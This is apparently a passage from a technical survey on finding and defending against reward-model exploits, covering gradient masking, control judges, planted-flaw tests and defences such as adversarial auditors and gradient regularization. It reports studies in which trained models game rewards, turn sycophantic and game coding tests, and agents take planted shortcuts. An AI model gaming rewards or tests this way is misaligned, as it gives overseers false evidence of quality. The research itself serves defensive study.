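### Experiments that would separate the readings

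The experiment that needs the least compute inserts a single token. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so scoring every one in all eight solutions takes about 1.2 million evaluations. If the best token scores about 0.36, the insertion itself causes the damage and the gradient attack found nearly the best option. If some token scores 0.65, the gradient attack missed it.

The same evaluations also give the exact gradient. Let $\bar R(v)$ be the average score of the eight solutions with token $v$ inserted, and let $\pi_v$ be the probability that the attack gives to $v$, computed by a softmax over parameters $\Theta_v$. The expected score is $J=\sum_v \pi_v \bar R(v)$, and its derivative is

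$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Theta_v} = \pi_v\big(\bar R(v) - J\big).$$

A developer can compare this with the average Gumbel-Softmax gradient at several points in the run. A large difference would be direct evidence of masking, and the exact calculation has no sampling error.

There are too many possible 100-token sequences to try them all, so the gradient attack has to be compared with another search. Both should use the same eight solutions and put the tokens in the same position. The gradient attack scored 8,000 texts (1,000 steps on each of eight solutions), so a gradient-free search should get at least as many evaluations, and preferably more, since each evaluation gives it less information. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes a matched comparison of this kind on text classifiers, with a gradient attack and a random search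 that both choose ten tokens at the end of the input. The paper leaves out attacks that rewrite the input, on the grounds that they would not be comparable.

Uniformly random tokens are too weak for this purpose. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a leading reward model for general answers. They scored 800 random sequences of 2,048 tokens, and none scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They then trained a language model with GRPO, scrambling its output with a fixed permutation of the vocabulary before scoring so that the reward model received only gibberish. This training used only the reward model's scores and raised the success rate from 1.1% to 100%. A developer could use the same method to train a language model to write only the 100 inserted tokens, leaving the flawed solution unchanged.

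The remaining experiment gives the gradient attack the freedom that GRPO had. The developer replaces each solution with a single step of about a dozen free tokens and runs the Gumbel-Softmax attack on those. The sentence that GRPO found fits within these tokens, so a score close to 1 must be possible. If the attack still fails, the reason can't be a lack of exploits. A second version also tests deletion by truncating each flawed solution after every step in turn and letting the attack rewrite what remains.

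An attack that can rewrite steps might also correct them, and they would then deserve a high score. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) addresses this when it trains a generator to write deceptive steps. The generator gets 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and $-1$ for a correct step. An algorithm determines whether a step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The same check could filter the results of a gradient attack.

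The three readings predict different results:

| Experiment | Masked gradient | No exploit among the insertions | Weak optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free search over the same insertions | High scores | Low scores | High scores |
| Gumbel-Softmax gradient compared with the exact one | Disagreement | Agreement | Agreement |
| Gradient attack with more seeds, steps and starting points | Low scores | Low scores | High scores |
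| Gradient attack on a single free step | Low scores | High scores | High scores only with more effort |

If the gradient is masked, repeating the attack on the logits and with a soft minimum would show where the masking comes from.

Later work has covered parts of this design. *EST-PRM* (2026) edited 4,687 solutions in ways that should not change whether they are correct, then scored them with five process reward models. Qwen's model was among the most sensitive to extra steps, which is another reason to let an attack change the number of steps. The paper did not test adversaries that optimize the reward, leaving them for future work. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) comes closer. It optimizes whole solutions against a fixed process reward model's own score and counts only cases with a verified change in correctness. No one seems to have directly compared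 gradient and gradient-free attacks over the same edits on process reward models yet.

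## Confirming an exploit and interpreting a failed search

The sentence GRPO found was obviously an exploit of Qwen's process reward model. Most high-scoring outputs are harder to classify, and a search that finds nothing also needs interpreting.

### Labels from people and from ground truth

The most direct way to check a suspected exploit is to have people judge the output, or to compare it with a known correct answer. The judges should see the highest-scoring outputs mixed with ordinary ones, without the scores. If they know the scores, they may find fault because they expect to, and if they see no ordinary outputs, nobody can tell whether they are just strict.

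A language model judge is most reliable in blatant cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and records whether AI agents take them. For one Claude agent, a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 59 of 60 runs of a task where the agent nearly always cheated. On another task, where the data contained nothing to learn, the GPT judge flagged 22 runs and the Claude judge 15. They agreed on 51 of the 60, so eight of the nine disagreements were runs that only the GPT judge flagged. The Claude judge could have been lenient toward a model of its own family, so *BAITBENCH* also had a model from a third family rejudge all 1,258 runs. The same precaution makes sense when a generator, a reward model and a judge are related.

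### Control scores

People can judge a few hundred outputs, but tracking a whole training run requires a control score from an automatic judge that the search did not optimize against. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO to answer medical questions, using a small language model's grades as the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score, which served as the control, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

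Yang and colleagues rely on the two judges' scores moving in opposite directions, which a fixed difference in strictness cannot cause. They do not interpret the size of the gap between the scores, which widened from 29 to 44 points, because the control judge may simply be stricter. The scores could still diverge if the control judge's errors changed as the answers changed, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly accepted and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

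A control score that stays flat while the reward rises is also a warning of exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

A control is most useful when it makes different errors from the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-N with up to 405 draws. The conventional model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but a control reward model rated the conventional model's answers lowest. The control exposed this problem even though it appears to have been trained on the same comparisons as the other models. It would probably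 have missed any errors that came from those comparisons.

A control can also be too loosely related to the reward. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) optimized molecules for a docking program, which estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and rescored the best 50 with a separately trained neural network as a control. Its method beat a rival on the control score, and the paper concludes that the gains did not come from exploiting the docking program. But the rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.3 for both methods. The correlation may be low partly because the comparison included only top molecules, whose docking scores are close together. Even so, beating a rival on a loosely related score doesn't rule out that both methods exploited the program.

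The developer can measure how well the reward and the control agree before relying on the control. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) made this comparison for two programs that predict molecular structure. The programs agreed on overall folding but disagreed about how well two molecules fit together, which was the property the search was optimizing. The paper reports both scores and treats neither as the truth.

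### Edits that keep the content

A developer can test what a high score depends on by changing something that should not affect quality, keeping the rest, and scoring both versions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, comes with pairs of answers that differ in length, formatting, confidence of tone or repetition. It reports the average change in score, and that average divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The second number can make a small preference look large. If headings and bullet points raise the score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the second number is 2. That is a very large effect by the usual conventions, but a difference of 0.01 may hardly ever decide which answer scores higher.

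Tiwari and colleagues reworded their generator's solutions to held-out problems, without changing the mathematics, to examine what it had learned in the GRPO run against the small Skywork model. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain, a share the researchers attribute to style.

The figure is probably somewhat too high, because rewording tends to lower scores a little even on ordinary solutions. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores on those by 0.02 on average. If it lowers the smaller model's scores by the same amount, the share due to style is 38%. Rewording the original generator's solutions too would give a more direct correction.

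The other 57% may not reflect better mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%, so most of the reworded solutions were presumably still wrong. Rewording removes exploits that depend on phrasing but leaves those that depend on content, such as elaborate steps that don't advance the solution.

The edits need checking as well. If a rewording introduces a mistake, the score should fall, but the drop looks like evidence of a stylistic exploit. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o write the edits for their benchmark of edited solutions and confirm that the operations, results and conclusion were unchanged. People reviewed edits that moved the score by more than 0.5. Errors in edits that moved it less could still contribute to the average drop of 0.169, so it would be better to review a random sample too.

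### The gap to expect without optimization

A dispute about drug design shows how a control score can mislead. Renz and colleagues, in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), searched for molecules that a classifier would rate as active against a protein. For each of three datasets, they split the data in half and trained three random forests. The search maximized the score of one forest, which was trained on the first half. The other two were controls, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and the other trained on the second half.

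A forest's score is the share of its decision trees that vote "active", so it has no useful gradient. All three searches used only the scores. One was a genetic algorithm, one repeatedly retrained a recurrent network on its own best molecules, and one moved a swarm of candidates through a compressed representation of molecules. In each case the optimized score rose, while the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches had exploited quirks of one forest or its training data.

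That conclusion assumes that the forests gave similar scores to high-scoring molecules before any search. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested this assumption in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, trained the forests on the rest, and scored the held-out molecules along with close chemical relatives. Although no search had produced these molecules, the optimized score and the control score, which came from a forest trained on the other half of the training data, differed by about 0.3 among the top scorers. For the protein EGFR, the best molecules had optimized scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and control scores below 0.2. The EGFR dataset had only 40 active molecules, so each forest was trained on fewer than 20.

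A search that found more molecules like these would produce the same gap without exploiting anything new. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the forests agreed on held-out molecules. In one, they put similar molecules in both halves, and in the other they used forests less prone to memorizing individual molecules. The same three searches produced no major gap. However, they also started these searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random selection from a large database, so the better agreement may not fully explain the result.

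The rule that follows is to compare the gap with the gap expected at the same score without optimization. Let $R$ be the reward and $C$ the control score. The developer scores a large sample from the original generator with both and estimates

$$m(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big[C(x)\mid R(x)=r\big],$$

the average control score of ordinary outputs whose reward is $r$. The excess gap for the outputs of a search is then

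$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}\big[m(R(x)) - C(x)\big].$$

Wahi suggests a simpler correction, which subtracts the original generator's average gap. This works if the gap is the same at every score. But suppose ordinary outputs average 0.5 on both scales, while the few with a reward of 0.9 average 0.7 on the control. If a search produces outputs with a reward of 0.9 and a control score of 0.7, the simpler correction gives an exploitation estimate of 0.2, whereas $D$ is 0. If the control score is 0.4, $D$ is 0.3, and the search has found outputs that are worse than ordinary ones with the same reward.

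Langevin and colleagues applied a version of this test to the original searches. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from held-out molecules with a similar optimized score and computed the range that would contain 95% of such scores. The searches' typical control scores never fell below this range. But a range meant for individual molecules is a lenient test of an average. If control scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the range runs from about 0 to 0.4. A hundred independent molecules averaging 0.05 would pass, although their average is 15 standard errors too low. So the disagreement between the forests could explain the gap, but some exploitation may also have contributed, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge.

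The comparison also requires ordinary outputs that score as high as the optimized ones, because $m(r)$ is only a guess above the highest reward in the original sample.

A $D$ of 0 does not show that the reward model is sound either. The EGFR forest overrated its highest-scoring molecules before anyone optimized against it, and a chemist who synthesized them would have found them worse than predicted, whichever method had found them. The dispute is about whether the search or the classifier was at fault. For someone testing a reward model, a bad output with a high score is an exploit in both cases, and $D$ shows only whether the search made the overrating worse.

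Control scores can also rise as fast as the optimized score when the outputs are bad. In the tasks where the forests agreed, the recurrent network still produced molecules with repeated rings and long chains that no chemist would consider as a drug. *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies* (Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami, 2023) helps to explain this by dividing the overestimate of a generator's quality into two parts. One part would remain even with unlimited training data from the same source, because the predictor can't represent the true property everywhere. The other part comes from using the same limited data to train and evaluate the generator. In the paper's simulation with 128 training molecules, the first part was about twice as large as the second.

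A control model of the same type, trained on another part of the same data, can reveal only the second part. Kajino and colleagues prove that it estimates even that part poorly, because its error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ training examples, no faster than the bias it is supposed to measure. They recommend retraining on resampled data, an estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$. They used 20 resamplings, each with a new predictor and a new generator, which few developers could do for a large reward model. A control with a different design and different data is more practical and can also reveal some of the first part.

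### No exploit in N draws

If $N$ independent draws from a generator contain no exploit, the 95% upper bound on the generator's exploit probability $p$ is the value at which such a clean sample has a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. With 100,000 clean draws, exploits make up less than 0.003% of outputs.

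An exploit has a high score by definition, so the judges need to review only the outputs above a threshold fixed in advance, not all 100,000. Their mistakes weaken the bound. If they recognize only 60% of exploits, the bound rises to $5/N$. The bound also applies only to the average over prompts.

Above all, the bound applies only to the generator that produced the sample. If that generator produces exploits 0.3% of the time, picking the best of 64 outputs can return an exploit about 17% of the time. Training can raise the rate much further, even for an exploit too rare to appear in the sample.

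Outputs from an adaptive search such as GRPO don't satisfy the formula's assumptions, because each batch depends on earlier ones. Complete runs with different random seeds do. If ten runs find no exploit, the chance that such a run finds one is below 26% with 95% confidence. That is a weak assurance for ten training runs. (The exact formula is better here, since $3/N$ would give 30%.)

### Planted exploits

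A developer can learn more from a failed search by testing whether it finds a flaw that is certain to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed such a test for attacks on image classifiers:

1. Around a given image, draw random points well inside the distance that the attack may move, and others exactly at the limit.
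2. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last, and train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly. Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example.
3. Run the original attack on the modified classifier, and repeat the procedure for many images.
4. Try about as many random points as the attack used. If they succeed nearly as often, the attack is weak or the test is too easy.

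Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed to reach the required success rate of 95%. One attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time, because the code let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples every time, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less.

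The more planted exploits a search finds, the stronger the evidence when it finds no real ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward model has an exploit within reach. If the search finds 95% of planted exploits, finding no real ones lowers that probability to about 5%. If it finds 4% of planted exploits, the probability falls only to about 49%. This calculation assumes that real exploits are about as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody can know beforehand.

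The test's difficulty therefore matters. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse. In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and they could not make the test harder. In the other, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on the starting images. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defences, so an attack that fails the test can still be worth running.

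For a reward model, the developer could choose some bad outputs in the feasible set and retrain the last layer so that these score high while ordinary outputs keep their scores. Adding a bonus to the finished score would test the wrong gradient, although it would be simpler. A smooth bonus gives the search a usable gradient even if the reward model's own gradient is masked, and a stepped bonus has no gradient even if the reward model's own is fine. The retraining should also keep the range of scores the same, because changing it could add or remove saturation.

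*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to be the closest published experiment on reward models. It plants biases in a language model judge and trains a generator against it. Because the biases are known, the paper can identify the training step at which the generator starts to exploit one. It also examines how discoverable and how exploitable the biases are. Those properties matter for any test with planted exploits, because even a search that doesn't need the judge's gradient could miss a flaw that its generator almost never triggers.

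Whoever runs the search should not know what the planted flaws are. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) followed this rule when it tested whether a language model could find planted flaws in medical risk models by querying them. All three runs found a flaw that changed the predictions for 1% of patients by 3.85 in log-odds. All three missed one that changed the predictions for 18% of patients by 0.58, yet they found another that was only slightly larger, at 0.63 for 24% of patients. A simple audit script found all three flaws. A single planted flaw therefore reveals little about what a search can miss, so it is better to plant several of different kinds.

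### Reporting a failed search

A report should let readers work out which exploits the search would have found. The table shows what such a report might contain for a hypothetical test of an image reward model.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Feasible set | Images for 200 prompts from one generator with a small adapter and no KL penalty |
| Definition of an exploit | Score above a threshold fixed in advance, and at least two of three people who can't see the score call the image bad |
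| Sampling | 100,000 images from the original generator, about 1,000 of them above the threshold, no exploits |
| Training | 10 GRPO runs and 10 pathwise runs of 128,000 images each, no exploits among the 100 highest-scoring images of any run |
| Gradient check | Pathwise and score-function estimates agreed early in training but not late |
| Control scores | As high as for ordinary images with the same reward |
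| Planted exploits, each with a probability of one in a million | GRPO found 9 of 10, pathwise training found 2 of 10, and random sampling with the same budget would find about 1 of 10 |

The highest-scoring images should accompany the report, so that others can judge them too.

These results show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 of the original generator's images for these prompts are exploits above the threshold. They also show, with the same confidence, that a GRPO run of this length has less than a 26% chance of producing an exploit among its 100 highest-scoring images. The pathwise runs add little evidence, because they found hardly more planted exploits than random sampling would.

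Twenty training runs with two different optimizers found no exploits, but this does not justify concluding that the reward model is safe to optimize. Ten of those runs would probably have missed an exploit if one existed, and nobody tested longer runs, other prompts or a generator without the adapter restriction.

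## Training a reward model to resist without hiding its gradient

A developer who finds exploits can add them to the reward model's training data as bad examples and retrain it. If the same attack then fails, the retraining may have removed the exploits, or it may have taught the reward model to mask its gradient. Image classifiers have learned to mask their gradients under very similar training.

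### How a classifier learns to mask its gradient

Adversarial training looks for classifier parameters $w$ that minimize the loss $\ell$ on the worst image near each training image:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Finding the worst change $\delta$ takes many gradient steps per image, so researchers often used a single step instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to move every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that should raise the loss.

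With this shortcut, the training loss can fall because the classifier becomes robust, so that no nearby image has a high loss. It can also fall because the loss surface becomes so curved that a single step lands on an easy image, although harder ones are just as close. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) calls the second case a "degenerate" minimum and compares it to reward hacking, because the training reaches its formal objective without the intended result.

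"Ensemble Adversarial Training" reports gradient masking in an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained against a one-step attack. The table shows the error rates of that classifier and an undefended one under three attacks, all with the same limit on the total change to each image.

| Attack | Undefended classifier | Trained against the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
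| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained classifier was wrong on 22% of ordinary images, so the one-step attack seemed to do almost nothing. But replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction, even though it was larger on average than the undefended classifier's.

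Later work found that a classifier can change abruptly from real robustness to masking, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. They trained classifiers with FGSM on small images and attacked them with 50 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. Accuracy under attack was 0% when the training attack had started from the original image, and 44% when it had started from a random point nearby. Doubling the size of the training step brought accuracy back to 0%, even with the random start. All three classifiers were 85% to 86% accurate on ordinary images, so testing on those images alone would not have revealed the failures.

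*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy against FGSM suddenly rose while accuracy against a 10-step attack collapsed. A fix may only postpone the collapse. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports one after about 30 passes with plain FGSM and after about 180 with a modified version.

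Training against attacks that take several gradient steps helps prevent gradient masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that one-step and multi-step attacks reach similar losses throughout multi-step training, but that a large gap opens up during one-step training. However, *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training still masks gradients.

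### The same ambiguity in a reward model

A reward model that learns only from the outputs of a pathwise optimizer can lower its loss in the same two ways. Suppose an output is a number $x$, the reward model scores it $0.5x$, and the output at $x=2$ is bad. An attack that starts from an ordinary output at $x=0$ and can move up to 2 ends at $x=2$, with a score of 1. If retraining compares this output with the ordinary one, the loss is $\log(1+e^{1}) = 1.31$.

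The reward model can remove the exploit by scoring all outputs between 0 and 2 equally, which lowers the loss to 0.69. This is the lowest possible loss, because the attack never ends below its starting score. The reward model can instead add the small ripples described earlier, so that $R(x) = 0.5x + 0.05\sin(100x)$. An attack that takes small steps stops at the nearest crest, $x = 0.017$, with a score of 0.058, and the loss is 0.72. This loss is almost as low, but the rippled reward model still gives the output at 2 a score of 0.96.

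Keeping old exploits in the training data makes this much less likely. If the comparison between 0 and 2 stays in the data, the rippled model has a loss of 1.28 on it and gains little from its ripples. The risk should therefore be greatest when training generates new attacks at every update and discards the old ones, as FGSM training does. Even with stored exploits, a reward model might learn narrow dips around them and still overrate similar outputs, so it is better to test the model on exploits from a search that supplied none of the training data.

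As a related remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose taking some of the training attacks from other classifiers whose parameters stay fixed, so that training can't weaken those attacks by spoiling a gradient. In one of their classifiers, the error under the one-step gradient attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, while the worst error under attacks transferred from other models fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. A developer who compared the two versions using only the gradient attack would have kept the one that was more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

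The remedy did not stop multi-step attacks that used these classifiers' own gradients. It may also work less well for reward models, whose exploits transferred poorly in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments. Searching the reward model itself without using its gradient is probably a better way to find training examples.

### Retraining on exploits and filtering them out

Bukharin and colleagues retrain reward models on the exploits that Adv-RM finds. Adv-RM searches with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the reward model's gradient, so masking the gradient isn't enough to protect a reward model from it. They pair each exploit with an ordinary answer that scored above average, label the ordinary answer as preferred, and add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it with a newly trained language model. After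 two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

That result alone is weak evidence, because the reward model had learned from the same kind of attack. Ordinary training provides better evidence. With the retrained reward model, a generator kept improving for two to three times as many steps, according to judges it was not optimizing. Its best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was to delay exploitation. Both the attack and the ordinary training used RLOO, a form of REINFORCE, and Bukharin and colleagues report no attack that followed the retrained model's gradient. The reward model therefore seems to have fewer exploits that reinforcement learning can reach within that many steps, but its resistance to pathwise training is unknown.

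The method is also hard to scale up. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting generator worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. The two rounds tripled total compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

Adv-RM also misses errors that both of its reward models share. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to catch these by looking inside the reward model. They train a language model, the Hacker, with PPO to get high scores, while a small network, the Auditor, learns to recognize its exploits from the reward model's last internal layer. The Hacker also gets a higher reward for answers that the Auditor accepts. Afterwards, they freeze the Auditor and train the real generator on

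$$R_{\text{gated}}(c,x) = R(c,x)\,A(c,x)^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a score of $-2$ by a small number would raise it.

The table compares several defences tested on an 8-billion-parameter language model. For each defence, it gives the model's rate of sycophancy (abandoning correct answers when the user disagrees), its helpfulness score, and how often it gamed the tests in programming tasks.

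| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best, but code gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. Its advantage over retraining may come from being a separate network trained only to detect exploits, whereas a reward model must also rank ordinary answers. Beigi and colleagues instead argue that the Auditor works continuously, while a generator can eventually find a way around a retrained reward model. Their explanation is less likely, because the Auditor is also frozen while the generator trains.

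The reward model is unchanged, so all its exploits work again if anyone uses its score without the Auditor. The Auditor also generalizes unevenly. When it was trained on another kind of exploit and tested on code gaming, or the reverse, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Beigi and colleagues tested the gated reward only with PPO, and its form could easily keep other attacks from finding exploits. If the Auditor gives an answer a probability of 0.01, the gate multiplies its score by 0.0001 when $\gamma$ is 2. Small changes to such an answer then barely affect the gated reward, as with a saturated sigmoid. An attacker can avoid this by maximizing $\log R + \gamma \log A$, which ranks answers in the same order but doesn't flatten out where $A$ is small.

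A similar problem can occur during the Auditor's training. Beigi and colleagues note that if the Auditor improves too quickly, the Hacker gets "uninformative gradients", so they pause the Auditor's training whenever it is catching most of the Hacker's recent answers. Without these pauses, the Hacker could stop finding exploits because it had nothing to learn from, and the Auditor would look better than it was.

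### Changing how the generator trains

Other defences leave the reward model alone and restrain the generator. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a penalty for steepness from the expected reward $J$ and maximize

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the penalty. This favors flat optima, where small changes to the generator's parameters $\theta$ hardly affect the expected reward. The flatness is thus measured over the generator's parameters, and it takes further assumptions to connect it to the reward model's errors.

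The main assumption is that true quality changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between outputs. If the reward model's scores for two outputs a distance $\delta$ apart differ by more than $L\delta$, the gap in scores must be larger than the gap in true quality. Ackermann and colleagues prove that a generator at a flat optimum rarely produces such pairs if its outputs vary by Gaussian noise and the reward is smooth. Language models meet neither condition, so the evidence for using the method on them is experimental.

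The experimental support for gradient regularization is fairly strong. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Its accuracy was 37.5% before training. After training, it was 1.9% without any penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In a smaller model, exploitation took the form of excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization and 52.8% with a KL penalty. All of this training used score-function gradients.

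Gradient regularization should help against narrow, steep exploits, but it doesn't protect against broad ones. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the generator always wrote the same opening sentence and always scored 1.0. Slightly different parameters would probably produce the same sentence, so the expected reward is flat, its gradient is zero, and the penalty would have no effect. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favor flat but incorrect optima, although they know of no reward with this property. The process reward model in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment seems to have it.

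A KL penalty also acts on the generator. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that it mainly changes how long exploitation takes. Image generators trained with and without the penalty showed similar exploits once they reached similar rewards, though the paper gives no measurements for this comparison. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that the penalty restrains two equally likely images with the same score by the same amount, even if one is good and the other is overrated.

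A penalty mainly delays exploitation only if it is weak enough for the reward to reach the same level as it would without the penalty. A stronger penalty can keep an exploit rare however long training lasts, but it also limits improvements. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, the penalty reduced sycophancy by 14 points and helpfulness by 9.

He and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by applying the penalty to only about 10% of images, those that rank much higher on the target reward than on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. Neither of these two reliably preferred correct images to broken ones in Hong and colleagues' test, so they would probably fail to flag many images with structural errors.

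Combining several rewards changes the optimization target. *Explicit Critic Guidance* found that adding a human preference model to an object-detector reward brought back richer backgrounds, but shortcuts could still take over after enough training. The paper also recommends stopping training early.

None of these defences supports a claim about the reward model itself. The runs that ended at 1.9% and 67.8% used the same mathematics judge.

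### Bounds that hold for every optimizer

Some guarantees don't depend on how anyone searches. A reward model has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|R(x) - R(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

If a reward model's score $R$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between outputs, no output within a distance $r$ of an ordinary output $x$ can score above $R(x) + Lr$. This bound holds whether the search uses a gradient, reinforcement learning or chance, so masking can't undermine it. For a neural network, the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference is a valid $L$, though it is usually far larger than necessary.

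The bound is loose for outputs that are far apart. Suppose the images are 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour channels and values from 0 to 1. An extra finger might change 7,500 of these values by about 0.3 each, which is a distance of 26. To take a full point off for the finger, the reward model needs an $L$ of at least $1/26 \approx 0.038$. Two unrelated images might differ by about 0.3 in every value, a distance of 266, and with that $L$ the bound allows their scores to differ by 10 points. A much smaller $L$ would make the bound useful for unrelated images, but the reward model could no longer take a full point off for the finger.

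Randomized smoothing bounds the slope of the score without any analysis of the network. The developer replaces a score between 0 and 1 by its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the image. The slope of this average in any direction is $\frac{1}{\sigma}\mathbb{E}[R(x+\sigma\xi)\,\xi_u]$, where $\xi_u$ is the noise in that direction. This is largest if the score is 1 whenever $\xi_u$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the slope is at most $0.4/\sigma$. With quite heavy noise, $\sigma = 0.25$, the bound becomes useless at a distance of 0.63, where it allows the score to change by its full range. An image moves that far if every pixel value changes by a fifth of one brightness level out of 255.

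For text, one could bound the change in score per edited word, but an exploit such as a single opening sentence may share almost nothing with an ordinary solution. These bounds are all useful only very close to known outputs, which is where classifier attacks take place but where relatively few of a generator's exploits are likely to be.

A certificate may also concern something other than outputs. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute how much the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to change before an answer moved from above its group's average score to below it, or the reverse. Their radius is

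$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert},$$

where $A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the answer's representation in the layer before the last, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. Training then gives less weight to answers with a small radius. An answer that scores 0.2 above average at a distance of 4 has a radius of 0.05, while an exploit that scores 3 above average at the same distance has a radius of 0.75. The certificate would treat the exploit as the more reliable of the two. The method may still reduce exploitation when the reward model is only slightly wrong, but it doesn't limit how high a bad output can score.

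### If only pathwise training will ever be used

A masked gradient might protect a developer who uses only pathwise training, but this depends on conditions that are easy to break. The case for masking is stronger for reward models than for classifiers. Athalye and colleagues could dismiss masking in classifiers because an attacker can choose another method. A reward model often has no attacker. The developer chooses the optimizer, and an exploit that the optimizer never reaches does no harm.

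One is that nobody uses the score to select outputs. Developers often generate several outputs from a trained generator and keep the one with the highest score, as *Explicit Critic Guidance* does with its image generators. Selecting this way can return exploits far more often than the generator produces them.

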